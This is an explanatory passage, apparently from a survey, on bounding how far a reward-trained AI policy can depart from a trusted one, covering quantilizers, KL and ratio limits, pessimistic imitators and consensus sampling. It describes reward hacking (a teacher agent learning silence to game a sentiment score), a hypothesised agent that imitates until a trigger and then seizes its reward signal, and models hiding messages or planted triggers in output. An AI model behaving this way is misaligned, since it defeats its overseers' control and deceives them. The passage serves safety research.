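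A finer calculation covers every event of that size. With logit errors of at most 0.01, the KL is at most 0.00005 per token, or 0.05 for the whole text. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum of small random steps is likely to drift, a text from the new policy has a log ratio above 2.1 with probability below one in a billion. The other texts in the event contribute at most e<sup>2.1</sup> × 10<sup>−9</sup>, so the event's total probability under the new policy is below nine in a billion.

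Uniform accuracy of the logits is therefore a strong guarantee, but it is hard to obtain because it must hold in every context, including openings the trusted policy would never generate.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer enforces a ratio bound by design. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as an error-tolerant framework for software agents. The designer supplies a trusted distribution over actions and a proxy reward, an imperfect score for what the designer wants. A 0.01-quantilizer picks an action at random from the top 1 per cent of the trusted distribution, ranked by proxy reward. Keeping only the top share q of the distribution multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q, so k = log(1/q).

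The ratio bound limits the harm from anything the proxy leaves out. If that harm is never negative and averages c under the trusted distribution, it averages at most c/q under the quantilizer. No policy with the same ratio bound has a higher expected proxy reward, because the quantilizer gives the actions with the highest proxy reward as much probability as the bound allows.

Suppose the proxy rewards of trusted actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the hidden cost averages 0.0002. The quantilizer's expected performance is then at least

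1 − q/2 − 0.0002/q

The best choice is q = 0.02, which guarantees 0.98, while plain imitation achieves about 0.5. However, the bound limits excellent actions as much as disastrous ones. If the trusted person would think of an excellent plan once in a million tries, this quantilizer chooses it at most once in 20,000.

Hidden benefits can break the guarantee. Suppose half of the trusted actions have a hidden harm of 100 and the other half a hidden benefit of 100. The average hidden effect is zero, but the proxy may rank the harmful half higher, and a quantilizer with q = 1/2 then loses 100 every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

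Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies, such as rewarding a hopping robot for leaning forward. In all three, reinforcement learning exploited the proxy, and quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning by the true measure. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly outperformed imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game where the theoretical guarantee applies. One likely reason is that Carey only approximated quantilizers, by training networks to imitate the top demonstrations, and the top 1 per cent of 380 pinball games is about four games.

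The bound also loosens when a quantilizer makes many separate choices. With q = 1/2 for each of 30 actions, some sequences can become 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, times more likely. To keep a single factor for the whole sequence, the quantilizer has to rank whole plans. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model. Best-of-N sampling also satisfies a ratio bound. The chosen answer must be among the N that the model drew, so no answer becomes more than N times more likely. A factor of e<sup>10</sup> permits about 22,000 draws per answer, which takes a lot of compute. Training a quantilizer instead is an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of the research organization Forethought.

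### Staying close to an imitator

The trusted policy is usually that of one or more people, and the reference model only imitates them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy can stay close to the reference model and still be far from the human policy.

Unlike ordinary distances, KL does not obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be near a third without being near each other. Suppose the imitator is the policy described earlier that copies its target perfectly except for one harmful answer in a million. The KL from the person to this imitator is tiny, but the KL from the imitator to the person is infinite. A new policy identical to the imitator therefore also has infinite KL to the person. If training allows the new policy a KL of up to 10 nats relative to the imitator, the harmful share can rise to 76 per cent.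 A ratio bound with k = 10 would limit it to 2.2 per cent.

The main theorem shows that even an ideal imitator assigns some probability to behaviour the person would never show. A Bayesian imitator weights hypotheses about how the person acts and predicts with their weighted average. In the theorem, the hypotheses are all possible computer programs, as in Solomonoff induction. A program of ℓ bits starts with weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, which rises or falls with the accuracy of its predictions.

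Now take any event E that has never happened. For every program that describes the person, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until E occurs and then switches to pursuing reward almost optimally. The extra length, Δ, covers a description of E, the reward function and a target value, plus a constant for the code that searches for good actions. The longer program starts with at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the weight of the original. Since both have made identical predictions so far, no demonstration has changed that ratio. When E occurs, at least a 2<sup>−Δ</sup> share of the imitator's total weight therefore lies on the reward-seeking policy π, and so

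π(y) ≤ 2<sup>Δ</sup>β(y) for every continuation y

where β is the imitator. The KL from π to β is then at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. This inequality is itself a ratio bound, so a ratio bound relative to the imitator fails too unless k is below 0.69Δ. Before E, the agent can act exactly like the imitator and spend nothing.

The result is alarming if nearly maximal reward requires something terrible, such as seizing control of the reward signal. It doesn't show that every KL limit fails, because ten nats is only about 14 bits, which is hardly enough to encode a search procedure in any ordinary programming language. But Δ does not grow with the length of the episode, while the total KL allowed by a per-token limit does. A limit of 0.1 nats per token allows 1,000 nats over 10,000 tokens, or more than 1,400 bits.

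More demonstrations help very little, because there is always some simple event that has not happened yet, such as the step counter reaching a very large round number. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Total variation cannot replace KL because it counts every unit of probability moved equally, wherever that probability goes. The best policy within a total variation limit therefore moves probability only to actions that maximize the reward, even when the reference model is a perfect copy of the person. With a limit of 0.01, the policy can, in one episode out of 100, carry out a plan that the person would never choose.

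### The silent teacher

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested whether a real language model has this weakness, using Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that predicts text. Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and an agent that started from the same model learned to play the teacher. A separate network rated the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of the ratings. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. A constant penalty per token was hard to tune because it stopped restraining the agent once the agent found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, so they gave the agent a fixed KL budget for each conversation.

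With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the rating network scored as a neutral 0.5, and the short turns left room for more rewards. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After several empty turns, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more of them, so continuing the pattern added little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher moved the conversation in the same direction but could not always keep it there. When the experimenters doubled the conversation's length without changing the budget, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

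When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 10-nat teacher in 85 per cent of comparisons and to the 20-nat teacher in 89 per cent. The experimenters doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the 10-nat teacher is further from real teachers than one would expect from its budget, because e<sup>10</sup> is about 22,000.

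The experiment supports the claim that training can produce simple behaviour that people don't show but to which an imitator assigns a substantial probability. It doesn't test the whole theorem, since the simplicity of silence didn't come from its being optimal, Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator, and the outcome was rude rather than catastrophic.

Some informal replies suggest that the problem may lie in the level of description at which KL is measured. The discussion post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that the penalty mostly shapes sentences rather than long-term plans. A commenter on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suspects, without having tested the idea, that strange policies would stand out in high-level summaries of their output. The KL between summaries can never exceed the KL between the full texts, so measuring it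 on summaries would help only if they had a separate and much smaller KL budget.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains the reward model to give low estimates for unfamiliar answers. A KL penalty made the policy much better when it was trained with an ordinary reward model, but worse when it was trained with the pessimistic one. This is encouraging, but it provides no bound on rare events, and a single answer that the reward model still overrates could undo the benefit.

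### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues' remedy is to replace the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had designed for a different purpose in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The pessimistic imitator considers only the leading hypotheses about the person it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. When these probabilities sum to less than one, the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person for help.

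For example, suppose three hypotheses remain about what the person would do with an old backup:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive it | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Leave it | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wipe it | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask the person | | | | 0.3 |

If the true description of the person is among the leading hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Replacing the imitator's probabilities with the person's can then only lower log(π/β), so

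KL(π‖person) ≤ KL(π‖imitator)

Any limit on a policy's KL divergence from the imitator now also limits its divergence from the person, and the same argument works for ratio bounds. The principle changes from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". In the example, a policy with finite KL divergence from the imitator can never wipe the backup on its own.

A parameter α determines how many hypotheses count as leading. If the true one starts with weight w, it stays among them forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. With w = 10<sup>−6</sup> and α = 10<sup>−8</sup>, that is 99 per cent. But a smaller α keeps more hypotheses, which disagree more often and so produce more questions. The probability θ<sub>t</sub> of asking at step t satisfies

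E[ Σ θ<sub>t</sub>³ ] ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12)/α³

where |A| is the number of actions. The sum is finite, so questions must become rarer in the long run. With two actions and the values above, however, the limit is about 5 × 10<sup>31</sup>, which would permit a question at every step of any realistic deployment.

A small simulation by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda did much better than this bound. Their imitator started with 531,441 hypotheses and learned how a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. In 20 runs of about 12,000 recommendations each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. The true hypothesis was in the collection, as the theorem requires, and the travel agent's behaviour followed a very simple pattern.

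Asking for help can make rare events more likely, even without any training for reward. At each step an action is at most 1 + θ<sub>t</sub> times as likely as if the person had acted alone, because the person's answer can add up to θ<sub>t</sub> times its usual probability. Over 1,000 steps with θ<sub>t</sub> = 0.01, these factors multiply to about 21,000. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that sufficiently unlikely events remain unlikely while the true hypothesis stays among the leading ones, although the bound on their probability falls only as a power of the logarithm of the original probability.

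Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic class of hypotheses. A group of separately trained networks could stand in for the leading hypotheses, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. The designer also has to choose α without knowing w. A person has to be available to answer the imitator's queries, perhaps indefinitely, which is a serious drawback for a system meant to act alone.

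The theory's criticism applies to optimization against an imitator, and imitation itself could still be fairly safe. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction.

### Agreement between several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, get a ratio bound from several models without knowing which of them are safe. Their algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and asks how likely every model was to give that answer. If s is the number of models assumed safe, it accepts the answer with probability

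(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities)

If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R failed attempts it gives no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe and the third hides a message in its text. One such text has probability 0.001 under the third model and 10<sup>−12</sup> under each of the others. The algorithm accepts it about three times in a billion. It accepts an ordinary answer 75 per cent of the time if the answer's probabilities under the three models are 1 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup>.

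In each round, the algorithm returns a given answer with probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it. This cannot exceed the average probability that the safe models assign to it. Over R rounds, the algorithm is therefore at most R times as likely to return an answer from any harmful set as the safe models are on average. The bound holds even if nobody can define the harmful set or recognize its members. It gives little protection against a jailbreak that works on all the models, but a planted trigger fails unless the attacker planted it in more models than the algorithm allows for.

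The algorithm is useful only if the safe models often agree. If two of the three models are safe and their output distributions overlap by 0.2, the chance of no answer is at most 0.9<sup>R</sup>, which falls below 1 per cent at R = 44. For long texts the overlap can be exponentially small, even between safe models, and the algorithm then almost never answers.

In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The algorithm never returned such a picture. With R = 1 it gave no answer for 37 per cent of the prompts, and with R = 4 it always answered. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12 per cent. The source was also easy to detect because it assigned its own pictures a probability of 1.

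*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that always answers and excludes models it identifies as unsafe for a task. Kalai and colleagues show that, without information about which models are unsafe, an algorithm that never abstains cannot guarantee a factor below 1/Z. Here Z is the sum, over all possible answers, of the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to each answer. If Z is 0.001, some set of answers may be 1,000 times as likely under the algorithm as under the s models least likely to produce it.
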